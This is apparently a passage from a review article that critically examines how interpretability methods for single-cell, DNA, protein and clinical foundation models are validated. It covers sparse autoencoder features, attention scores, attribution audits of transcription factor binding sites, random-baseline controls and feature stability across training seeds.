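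In *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, 40% of the 20 most important features lack an annotation, compared with 46% of all the features tested. These figures do not support the paper's description of the most important features as disproportionately unlabelled. Annotation was still a poor guide to a feature's influence, so a study limited to annotated features would have missed eight of the top 20.

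The same experiments make weak ablation results harder to interpret. Switching off three features from one pathway together had, on average, only 59% of the sum of their separate effects. Features therefore seem partly redundant, but the redundancy may have little to do with pathways, since the only trio that mixed features from two pathways gave a similar figure of 56%.

### Attention scores and simple baselines

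Geneformer and scGPT also have attention weights, which determine how much the embedding of one gene draws on those of the others. Researchers often interpret a large weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (February 2026) tested this by using the weights to predict which genes change when another gene is silenced.

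In K562 cells, Geneformer's attention reached an AUROC of 0.704, about the same as the plain correlation between two genes' expression (0.703). Ranking genes by how much their expression varies from cell to cell reached 0.881.

This ranking is the same whichever gene researchers silence, so it contains no information about regulation. It works because genes that change easily or are easy to measure show up in many experiments. Combining it with average expression and the share of cells in which a gene goes undetected gave an AUROC of 0.895, and adding attention did not improve that score.

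Kendiukhov then compared each gene that changed with five unchanged genes that had similar expression statistics, a kind of matched control that the annotation test lacks. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.609, and attention still added no predictive value beyond the gene-level statistics.

Ablation similarly showed that a good match with TRRUST did not indicate which attention heads mattered for this prediction. Heads are the separate units through which attention works, and Geneformer has 324 of them. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST lowered the AUROC only from 0.704 to 0.701, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Switching off the TRRUST-matching heads did affect the model's output, so the edit was not simply too weak.

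The February preprint reported that it had no decisive positive control, so a failure could have come from the test itself. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, July 2026), adds simulated data with a planted regulatory network, which the procedure detected easily. The simulation gave every gene the same variance, so gene-level statistics had no predictive value. The simulation therefore does not show whether the procedure would detect a weak regulatory signal alongside strong gene-level predictors, as in real data.

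A second control used nine real transcription factors. Attention in Geneformer's late layers ranked TRRUST targets above other genes for all nine, with an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67. Gene expression may explain some of this, because adjusting for it in another analysis lowered attention's AUROC on TRRUST from 0.66 to 0.54. Keeping only TRRUST entries that specify activation or repression, which Kendiukhov considers better supported by experiments, hardly changed the results.

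The journal version therefore makes the narrower claim that attention contains some information about listed targets but does not help predict which genes change after silencing. Both can be true, because a direct target may barely change if other regulators compensate, while a gene that the silenced factor affects only indirectly may change a lot.

Kendiukhov's autoencoder test depends on both gene silencing and the TRRUST database. A transcription factor passes only if silencing it changes a feature and TRRUST lists enough of that feature's genes as its targets.

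### Finding the genes that drive a feature

*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) studied scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, using one embedding per cell. The features therefore activate on cells rather than on individual genes, and the researchers had to work out which genes were responsible.

For each feature, they took ten cells that strongly activated it and found the three most similar cells that did not activate it at all. They then replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in the similar cell. If $f(x)$ is the feature's activation in cell $x$ and $x^{(l)}$ is the same cell with gene $l$ replaced, the gene's importance is

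$$a_l = f(x) - f\big(x^{(l)}\big)$$

averaged over the pairs of cells. Because this is an intervention, a gene that merely accompanies the feature gets a score near zero. Replacing the highest-scoring genes reduced activation more than replacing genes chosen by their difference in expression. Like ablation, the method can still miss genes that substitute for one another.

Claye and colleagues ranked all genes by this score and tested whether genes from the same Gene Ontology process clustered near the top. This avoids the fixed cut-off of 20 genes, but gaps in the database still limit the test. No listed process includes 270 of scGPT's 1,200 input genes or 5,113 of scVI's 8,000.

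They also showed an immunologist 20 random features and 20 raw embedding dimensions from each model, without revealing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the dimensions, but nearly half of them had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the database test. Sometimes the two labels differed in precision. The immunologist linked one scVI feature to plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell, while the best Gene Ontology match was "positive regulation of immune response". The database label is not wrong, but it would fit many other features too.

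### A simulated network with known regulation

No complete list of regulatory relationships exists for real cells, so in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells in which every relationship was known. The simulated gene network has 128 genes, each with ten regulators. The researchers trained a version of scGPT on these cells and added a second neural network to predict how expression changes when a gene is disturbed.

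The researchers then used a method that traces each prediction back through the model and divides it among the inputs. One score measures how much each prediction depends on the information about which gene was disturbed, and another measures how much it depends on that gene's expression before the disturbance. They checked whether the scores were highest for the genes that the disturbed gene directly regulates.

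For comparison, they rewired the network at random 999 times, keeping each gene's number of regulators and targets the same. This matters because a score that only favours genes with many regulators could match the real network fairly well without identifying any particular relationship. Kendiukhov's attention study applied the same kind of control to co-expression scores, which reached an AUROC of 0.76 on TRRUST and still reached 0.69 on rewired versions of it.

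With the full network as the reference, even the score based on the gene's earlier expression identified direct targets slightly better than expected from the rewired networks. The expression changes in the simulated data identified them much better, so the model had learned only part of what the data contained.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then imitated the incomplete knowledge that biologists usually have. For each disturbed gene, they considered only the six other genes that changed most, and revealed which of those were direct targets. The scores still did clearly better than with two common controls, random targets and targets shuffled between disturbances. But the scores did no better than with the rewired networks. They picked out genes that change a lot without distinguishing direct targets from the rest.

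With only the simple controls, this would have looked like a discovery of regulatory relationships. The silencing test on Geneformer could also use the stricter control, by rewiring TRRUST so that each factor keeps the same number of targets and each gene keeps the same number of regulators. If about three of the 48 factors still passed with the rewired database, the original three would not be evidence that Geneformer's features represent regulation.

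## Binding sites and genome annotations in DNA models

Transcription factors control genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. Databases list many of these binding sites, so researchers can check whether an explanation of a DNA model's prediction highlights the letters the factor binds. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used this check to compare five interpretability methods on the same models and sequences. These methods explain one prediction at a time by scoring every letter of the input, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for features that recur across many inputs.

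### The task, the models and the methods

Laboratories use ChIP-seq to find where a factor binds in living cells. They use an antibody to pull out the factor with its attached DNA, then sequence the DNA fragments. The fragments pile up in peaks, typically a few hundred letters wide, which show roughly where the factor was but not which letters it bound.

Zhou and colleagues took peaks for five factors from the public ENCODE database and cut out 512 letters around the centre of each. The models had to distinguish these sequences from others of the same length and on the same chromosomes that did not overlap a peak. The researchers expected CTCF and MAX to be easy because their sites are long and distinctive, and GATA1 to be hard because its site is short and variable. They added SP1, which binds GC-rich DNA, and TBP, which binds AT-rich DNA in promoters (the regions where copying of a gene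 starts), to see whether base composition would mislead the methods.

They fine-tuned three foundation models for this task: DNABERT-2, which processes DNA in chunks of several letters; HyenaDNA, which processes it one letter at a time; and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), the most accurate of the three. NTv3 classified 85% to 95% of test sequences correctly, depending on the factor. DNABERT-2 classified only 59% correctly for MAX, so there may have been little for the methods to explain.

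The five methods score letters in different ways:

- In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time and records how much the prediction changes.
- Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a neutral reference input to the real sequence, adding up how strongly the prediction responds to each letter along the way.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input, and passes the difference in the prediction back to the letters.
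- LIME alters the sequence many times at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.
- The categorical Jacobian measures how a change at one position alters the letters that the model predicts at all the others.

### How far the methods agree

Zhou and colleagues ranked the letters of each sequence by the size of their scores. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. The average was −0.021 for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian. The researchers also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring letters by Jaccard similarity (intersection over union). The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

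The sets agree more than these figures suggest. Two sets of 20 letters with a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 share about 13 letters, or two thirds of each set, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a reanalysis of the audit, Han and Kim (2026) calculate that chance alone would give a similarity of only 0.020.

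The rank correlation depends mostly on letters outside the binding site. If two methods ranked the same 20 letters highest, in the same order, but ranked the other 492 at random, their correlation would be only about 0.11.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a sequence has two copies of a site and either one is enough to produce the model's prediction. Changing a letter in just one copy has no effect, so in silico mutagenesis gives both copies low scores, while integrated gradients may assign importance to both. The categorical Jacobian measures how positions depend on one another rather than how they affect the binding prediction, so its low agreement with the other methods is unsurprising. Relying on one method is still risky, but disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong.

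### Deletion and insertion tests

To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues intervened on the input. Their deletion test replaces letters with the neutral symbol N, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the predicted probability of binding, $p$, after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the sequence after step $k$ of $n$, the score is approximately

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

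This is the area under the probability curve. A faithful explanation should give a low value, because removing the most important letters should make the prediction fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a fully masked sequence and restores letters in the same order, so a faithful explanation should give a high value.

On NTv3, integrated gradients had the lowest deletion scores for most factors. For CTCF, the prediction fell fastest with in silico mutagenesis and slowest with DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods scored close to 1, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a sign that none reliably found the letters behind the prediction.

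High scores alone don't support that conclusion. If a model relies on the composition of the whole window, removing a few dozen letters will not change its prediction much, whichever letters a method picks. A model might also treat a long run of Ns as evidence of binding. Even a perfect explanation would then get a high deletion score.

Han and Kim fine-tuned a CTCF model that gave a fully masked sequence a binding probability of 0.596, above the usual cut-off of 0.5. In the deletion test, which masks letters in order of importance, the probability fell from 0.676 to 0.555, then rose to 0.767 when a quarter of the sequence was masked. Their MAX model gave a fully masked sequence a probability of 0.032, so the deletion test makes more sense for that model.

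For DNABERT-2, masking also changes how the model divides the sequence into chunks. Han and Kim counted about 112 chunks in an unmasked window and 186 after masking 50 letters. A change in the prediction may therefore come from the new chunks rather than the missing letters. Before running a deletion test, researchers should check the prediction for a fully masked input. They should also compare each method with deletion in random order.

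### Overlap with known sites

Zhou and colleagues measured biological match using binding sites from the database UniBind. For a site of $L$ letters, they found the stretch of $L$ letters with the highest total score and calculated what fraction of it overlapped the site.

On NTv3, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 for every method. For GATA1 and MAX, medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP most sequences scored close to zero. MAX scored poorly even though it was meant to be an easy case. However, its sites in the benchmark are only 10 letters long, one fewer than GATA1's.

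Han and Kim point out that these scores need a chance level. In a window of $N$ letters, a randomly placed stretch overlaps the site by an average of about

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N - L + 1}$$

The chance level is 0.038 for CTCF, whose sites have 19 letters, and 0.020 for MAX. Because sites cluster near the middle of the windows, a method that ignored the sequence but favoured the middle would score above it. Even allowing for the clustering, Han and Kim estimate from the audit's plot that CTCF, GATA1 and MAX scored six to seven times the chance level, while SP1 and TBP scored slightly below it. The overlap for GATA1 and MAX is therefore modest but real, and there is no sign that the methods found the SP1 and TBP sites.

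### A bad method or a bad model

The near-zero overlap for SP1 and TBP could come from what the models learned rather than from a failure of the interpretability methods. Suppose a model predicts SP1 binding by counting Gs and Cs in the whole window. A faithful explanation would give every G and C a similar score, so it would not single out the binding site. A method that highlighted the site would get a perfect overlap score but be wrong about the model, and a biologist who trusted it would wrongly expect a mutation in the site to change the prediction a lot.

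| | Faithful to the model | Not faithful to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the site | Good model and good method: the model uses the site | Bad method: the site is real, but the model relies on something else |
| Misses the site | Bad model, good method: the model relies on something else | Bad method: the model may or may not use the site |

The overlap score measures whether an explanation matches the known annotations, but not whether it reflects what the model computes. If the overlap is low, researchers may need to replace the model or its training data, or they may need to replace the interpretability method. They need a test of faithfulness to tell which. High overlap doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either, but this is easier to overlook because the explanation looks right.

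A faithful explanation can miss a transcription factor's expected binding site even when the model has learned real biology. The factor may attach to DNA indirectly, through another protein that binds the DNA, and the model may recognise that protein's site instead.

### What the SP1 and TBP models seem to use

Han and Kim fine-tuned their own models for the same five factors and explained them with integrated gradients. They chose negative sequences with the same GC content as the positives, which Zhou and colleagues do not mention doing. The chance levels in the table account for the clustering of sites. The "advantage" is the full model's AUC for separating bound from unbound sequences, minus the AUC of a classifier that only counts short runs of letters. The deletion effect compares removing high-scoring letters with removing random ones, in standard deviations, and is positive when the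 high-scoring letters matter more.

| Factor | Overlap | Chance level | Advantage over counting short runs | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.319 | −0.13 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.240 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.202 | 2.32 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 1.19 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.094 | 1.02 |

The paper is inconsistent about the source of its overlap figures. Its GATA1 value is well above the roughly 0.29 implied by Han and Kim's reading of the audit's plot, so the figures probably come from their own models.

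For SP1 and TBP, the highlighted letters miss the binding sites but affect the prediction clearly more than random letters do. These explanations belong in the "bad model, good method" cell of the earlier table. For CTCF, the explanations usually find the site, but removing the highlighted letters has no more effect than removing random ones. Because the CTCF model responds so strangely to masking, the deletion test is more likely at fault than the explanations.

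The gap between the three factors with good overlap and the two without is large enough to persist after retraining. The order within the top three is less certain. GATA1's chance-corrected overlap ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 over five training runs, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. MAX's ranged from 0.28 to 0.33 over three runs.

GC content alone cannot be the shortcut in Han and Kim's models, because it barely separates their positives from their negatives. Counts of short runs of letters separate them much better for SP1 and TBP. This suggests that the models use the overall mix of short runs in the sequence, but the evidence is indirect, since a six-letter run can also be SP1's core site, GGGCGG.

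The models also predict binding for random sequences. The TBP model gave them an average binding probability of 0.983, compared with 0.745 for real bound sequences, and the SP1 model gave them 0.946, compared with 0.917. One possible explanation is the pair CG, which is rare in most of the human genome but common in many promoters. A random sequence of 512 letters contains about 32 such pairs, compared with about five in a typical stretch of the genome of that length. Matching GC content does not remove this difference. The MAX model also gave random sequences a high probability (0.861), but integrated gradients still found MAX sites far more often than chance. A model can therefore respond to both composition and the binding site.

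GC content may have been an even simpler shortcut in the original audit. Han and Kim found that bound sequences for SP1 and TBP, the two factors Zhou and colleagues chose as opposites, are both about 58% G and C, compared with about 41% for the human genome as a whole. TBP's own site is AT-rich, but it often lies in GC-rich promoters.

*The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) kept promoter elements fixed and varied the AT content around them from 30% to 80%. DNA language models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the sequences as AT content rose, and they scored near chance on a test of sensitivity to the elements' positions.

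Researchers can test whether a model uses a site without applying any of the five methods. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments. Removing the site from real sequences tests whether the prediction depends on it, and inserting it into many randomised sequences tests whether it is enough to raise the prediction. As a control, Han and Kim also replaced an unrelated stretch of the same length. If removing the site lowers the prediction much more than this control does, failing to highlight the site counts against a method. If neither removal nor insertion has an effect, a high overlap score should count against the method.

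### How UniBind locates a site

Zhou and colleagues describe UniBind's sites as experimentally validated, but the experiment only locates the peak. A motif model then picks the exact letters. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021), in *UniBind*, used position weight matrices, which record how often each letter occurs at each position of a factor's known sites. In the usual form, a stretch of DNA $x_1 \dots x_L$ gets the score

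$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log_2 \frac{p_i(x_i)}{b(x_i)}$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of a letter at position $i$ of the site and $b$ is its frequency in general. The procedure has three steps:

1. Adjust a published matrix so that it separates the DNA near peak centres from other DNA with similar GC content.
2. Find a minimum matrix score and a maximum distance from the peak centre that together separate likely direct binding from the rest.
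3. Keep the highest-scoring match in each peak that meets both limits, if there is one.

This makes the labels partly circular. The first step resembles the models' training task, since both separate peaks from other DNA. If a peak contains a typical-looking site that the factor does not bind, UniBind may list it and a model may respond to it. UniBind and the models also rely on public ChIP-seq experiments, and may share some of them.

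The labels are still much better than a plain search for motifs. Riudavets Puig and colleagues found that UniBind's sites were more evolutionarily conserved than sites predicted from matrices alone. Mutating a sample of sites in cells would provide a more independent check, much as silencing genes does for single-cell models.

Incomplete labels may matter more for SP1 and TBP. Zhou and colleagues list how many sequences have a UniBind site. If half of their sequences come from peaks, about 83% of CTCF peaks have a site, compared with 71% for GATA1, 53% for MAX, 23% for SP1 and 11% for TBP. Most TBP peaks lack a site either because the factor attached indirectly or because its site was too unusual for the matrix, so a model trained to recognise these peaks has to use other evidence. The audit measures overlap only on sequences with a listed site, although the models were trained mostly on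 sequences without one.

### The survey and the proposed guidelines

Zhou and colleagues surveyed how researchers usually check explanations, using a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers on interpretability in genomics published from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 86% used only one interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and 2.81% (about 100 papers) tested explanations in the laboratory. Most papers presented one to three successful examples without mentioning failures.

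The broad pattern is convincing, but the laboratory figure of 2.81% is less certain than it looks. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and disagreed with the language model about the type of validation in 4% of them, a higher rate than the figure itself. The search also covered proteins, RNA and gene expression, so the survey's results are not specific to DNA models.

Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines, grouped into three levels of effort. At minimum, researchers should use at least three methods of different kinds, compare them with random scores or shuffled sequences, fix numerical criteria in advance, and report results for all test samples. With more computing time, they should test faithfulness against random masking and check whether explanations hold across different kinds of sequence. If they do laboratory experiments, they should choose targets from the whole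 range of scores, preregister those targets, and publish every result.

Most of these recommendations are sound, and the comparison with random scores would have improved the audit's own overlap results, as Han and Kim note. The riskier recommendation, from Zhou and colleagues, is to stop if methods disagree strongly or perform near chance, because the explanations are probably unreliable. For a model that counts Gs and Cs, a correct explanation would score near chance on overlap, so researchers who follow this rule could discard evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

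One defence of current practice is that some methods come with mathematical guarantees, such as completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the actual input and for a reference input. Zhou and colleagues reply that such guarantees don't ensure that a method finds meaningful biology. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method built to satisfy completeness automatically passes a test of it, so the guarantees are also weak evidence of faithfulness.

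Accurate models can rely on shortcuts such as GC content. Zhou and colleagues make this point against the argument that an accurate model must have learned real biology, so its explanations should reflect it. But the point also weakens their own use of overlap with known sites to judge methods, because an accurate model may not use those sites.

They object to visual inspection because people notice the examples that fit their expectations. They consider general benchmarks insufficient because images and tables lack features of DNA such as its two strands and combinations of short motifs. They also argue that laboratory work is too expensive to be the only test, and that researchers tend to reserve it for their most promising explanations. These objections do not rule out benchmarks with planted DNA signals, but such benchmarks cannot show what a model trained on real genomes has learned.

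### A named feature on new genomes

Researchers can also use genome annotations to test whether a feature's name fits new data. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a sparse autoencoder for layer 26 of the 32 layers in Evo 2, a DNA foundation model from the Arc Institute. The researchers chose that layer because its features looked the most biologically interesting, and they scored the features against genome annotations with the F1 method from *InterPLM*. Feature 19746 appeared to detect prophages, which are phage genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA.

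Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. It fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or fired in the wrong places. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which also takes account of true negatives ($TN$), the places where both the feature and the prophage are absent:

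$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The MCC is the Pearson correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. For example, if 50 of a genome's 1,000 segments belong to prophages and a feature marks 50 segments, 33 of them correctly, its MCC is 0.64.

The feature's average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a small neural network trained with labels on Evo 2's embeddings. This is a good result for one feature from an autoencoder trained without labels. The best conventional tool, geNomad, reached 0.794.

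The average may overstate the feature's performance. Lindsey and colleagues smoothed the predictions, adjusted them for each genome's baseline and removed short regions, using settings tuned separately for each model. This processing raised the supervised network's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. The feature's score may have risen as much, especially since the baseline adjustment corrects for the kind of noise the feature showed in some genomes.

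Missing labels can instead make scores too low. Lindsey and colleagues found 305 regions that at least two models marked as prophages but the reference did not list. They reviewed these regions by hand and judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 possible ones. Many of the others looked like degraded prophages or other kinds of mobile DNA. The reported scores may therefore be somewhat too low, but checking these regions could not reveal prophages that every model missed.

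Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the feature's uneven performance. Evo 2 may have learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or it may spread its information about prophages over several features. Comparing the feature with the supervised network on each genome would help to distinguish these explanations. Prophages that only the network finds would suggest that the information is spread over several features, while genomes where both fail would suggest that Evo 2 learned too little about those bacteria.

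## Tests that need no biological labels

Researchers can test an autoencoder feature without a known biological concept to compare it with. They can check whether the same feature appears when they retrain the autoencoder, whether a partly random autoencoder does as well, and whether removing the feature changes the model's output. These tests can show that a feature is an accident of training, but they can't show which biological concept, if any, it represents.

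### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual scores can distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that had little chance to learn. They studied language models rather than biomedical ones and began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

In one test, researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial embedding was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. The researchers then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

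When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they rebuilt about 67% of the variation in the embeddings. In a more realistic version of the test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types then rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

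The autoencoder can rebuild so much with so few correct features partly because some features are much more common than others. In the second version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Missing the rest barely worsens reconstruction. In biology, those rare features might be rare cell types or unusual protein motifs.

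The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions whose training was restricted. The first kept the decoder's feature directions fixed at random values. The second did the same with the encoder, which determines when each feature fires. The third required each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

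The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as Paris, without altering others.

| Autoencoder | Variation rebuilt | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
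| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard tests do not guarantee that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. This seems right, but their claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. On probing, the version with a random encoder keeps only about 62% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. Across models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each.

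The editing score also has a narrow range between failure and success. It averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On the language model Llama-3-8B, a baseline that reconstructed none of the variation scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder.

The strongest baseline keeps its decoder near its random start, but the decoder can still learn. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn when each feature should fire.

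The version with a random encoder is the most relevant to biology, because an F1 score or a correlation with a cell count depends only on when and how strongly a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Its features were clearly harder for a language model to describe. Descriptions of trained features predicted which texts would activate them with 90% accuracy, compared with 88% when the decoder was kept near its random start. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

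The same procedure works in biology, because researchers can train all three baselines on any model's embeddings, but the gaps may differ in size. Biomedical embeddings often have fewer dimensions, and random directions cover a smaller space more thoroughly. The closest of 10,240 random directions in the small ESM-2's 320 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.21 with any given direction, compared with 0.09 for the closest of 73,728 in Gemma. Random baselines might therefore do better on proteins than on text.

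To test whether matches with the labels depend on the autoencoder's training, researchers would have to train the baselines on the same tissue, protein or cell data as the real autoencoder and score them against the same labels. The shuffled-weight control in *InterPLM* instead tests whether matches depend on the foundation model's training.

Choosing features at random is a simpler control that has already been useful with proteins. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) trains a generator to produce flexible protein regions that activate 30 features chosen to target a particular part of the cell. For the nucleolus, where cells assemble ribosomes, a separate prediction model gave the generated sequences an average score of 0.99, compared with 0.17 when the 30 features were random and 0.14 before training. For P-bodies,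 droplets in which cells store and break down RNA, sequences scored only 0.05 with the chosen features and 0.27 with random ones. The choice of features clearly mattered for the nucleolus, although these scores are predictions rather than measured locations.

### Planted features in more realistic data

The artificial features of Korznikov and colleagues fire independently of one another, unlike most biological concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes some tend to fire together. It also arranges 10,880 of the features in hierarchies where a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does, much as every regulatory T cell is also a T cell.

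The best autoencoder detected its matched features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.974. The embeddings therefore contained enough information to detect the features almost perfectly, but the autoencoder failed to isolate some of that information. As the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, one type of autoencoder, which picks its features one at a time, reconstructed the embeddings more accurately, but its directions matched the true features less closely.

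How autoencoder types rank depends on how researchers train and score them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features before specific ones, recovered the planted features best. Matryoshka autoencoders ranked last when Korznikov and colleagues tested four types on the same benchmark with their own settings.

Planted features can also test the evaluation scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores that researchers commonly use for language models. With some settings, two scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training made it worse. The most reliable score was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. This is a reason for caution about biological studies that use only a few reference concepts, such as the five cell types used for PLUTO.

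Planted features are a favourable test for an autoencoder, since each one is a single direction, which is what autoencoders are designed to find. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. TopK recovered nearly all of the planted features when they were equally common, but on Gemma its partly random versions again scored close to the trained one. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how much they overlap, or whether all of them are single directions.

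A biological version could at least copy what biologists can measure, such as how rare each cell type is and which types occur together, but it would still test only the autoencoder. The simulated gene network that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built for scGPT is a broader test because the model first had to learn the planted relationships from data.

### Training again with a different seed

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a feature appears with only one seed, it may reflect the starting weights more than the foundation model.

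Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They paired the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for a small language model and 30% for Llama-3-8B. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other.

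Some features that appeared only once still had a clear meaning, so failing to reappear does not prove that a feature is meaningless. One of these features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear:

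$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a feature at similarity} \geq 0.7}{95}$$

Most features reappeared in nearly every run or almost none, with an average of about 0.75. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But each run's unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the embedding space as those of other runs, so the runs seem to have divided up the same information differently.

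Suppose a pathology model represents the size, darkness and irregularity of nuclei along three orthogonal directions. One autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each, while another learns a feature that blends all three equally. The blend has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each separate feature, so none of them counts as a match, although both autoencoders describe the same property of the tissue. Researchers who find an unstable feature should therefore check whether a group of features in the other runs carries the same information.

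Stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The paper also uses measurements from a single run to predict which features will be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, which could let researchers screen features without training many autoencoders.

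A higher percentage of stable features can be misleading if the total number of features has fallen. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. The share of working features found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but in one setting the penalty reduced the number of working features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

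Biomedical autoencoders have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied a model trained on patients' medical records. Across three seeds, 42% of features recurred at the input layer, where many respond to a single type of record entry, but only 21% recurred in a deeper layer. One deep feature, which responded mainly to high levels of troponin (a sign of heart damage), was the best single predictor of death. Sainsbury and colleagues still advise treating individual features as illustrations rather than reliable biomarkers.

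A perfectly stable feature can still be an artefact, since every run uses the same foundation model and the same data. If one hospital's slides are darker than the rest, every autoencoder may learn a feature for dark slides. Changing the seed rules out an accident of the starting weights, but to look for flaws in the data, researchers need data from other hospitals, scanners or laboratories.

### Swapping parts of the model

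Another test is whether parts of a model that supposedly do the same job can replace one another. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* because they found published explanations an unreliable reference for judging AI systems that interpret other models. One attention head had been published as a "previous-token" head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of the examples they checked. The language model behind their own system had also memorised at least one published explanation, so it could reproduce that explanation without analysing anything. A language model that describes protein features might similarly recall database entries.

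Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two attention heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A small change means that the heads are close. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the other heads in its proposed group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

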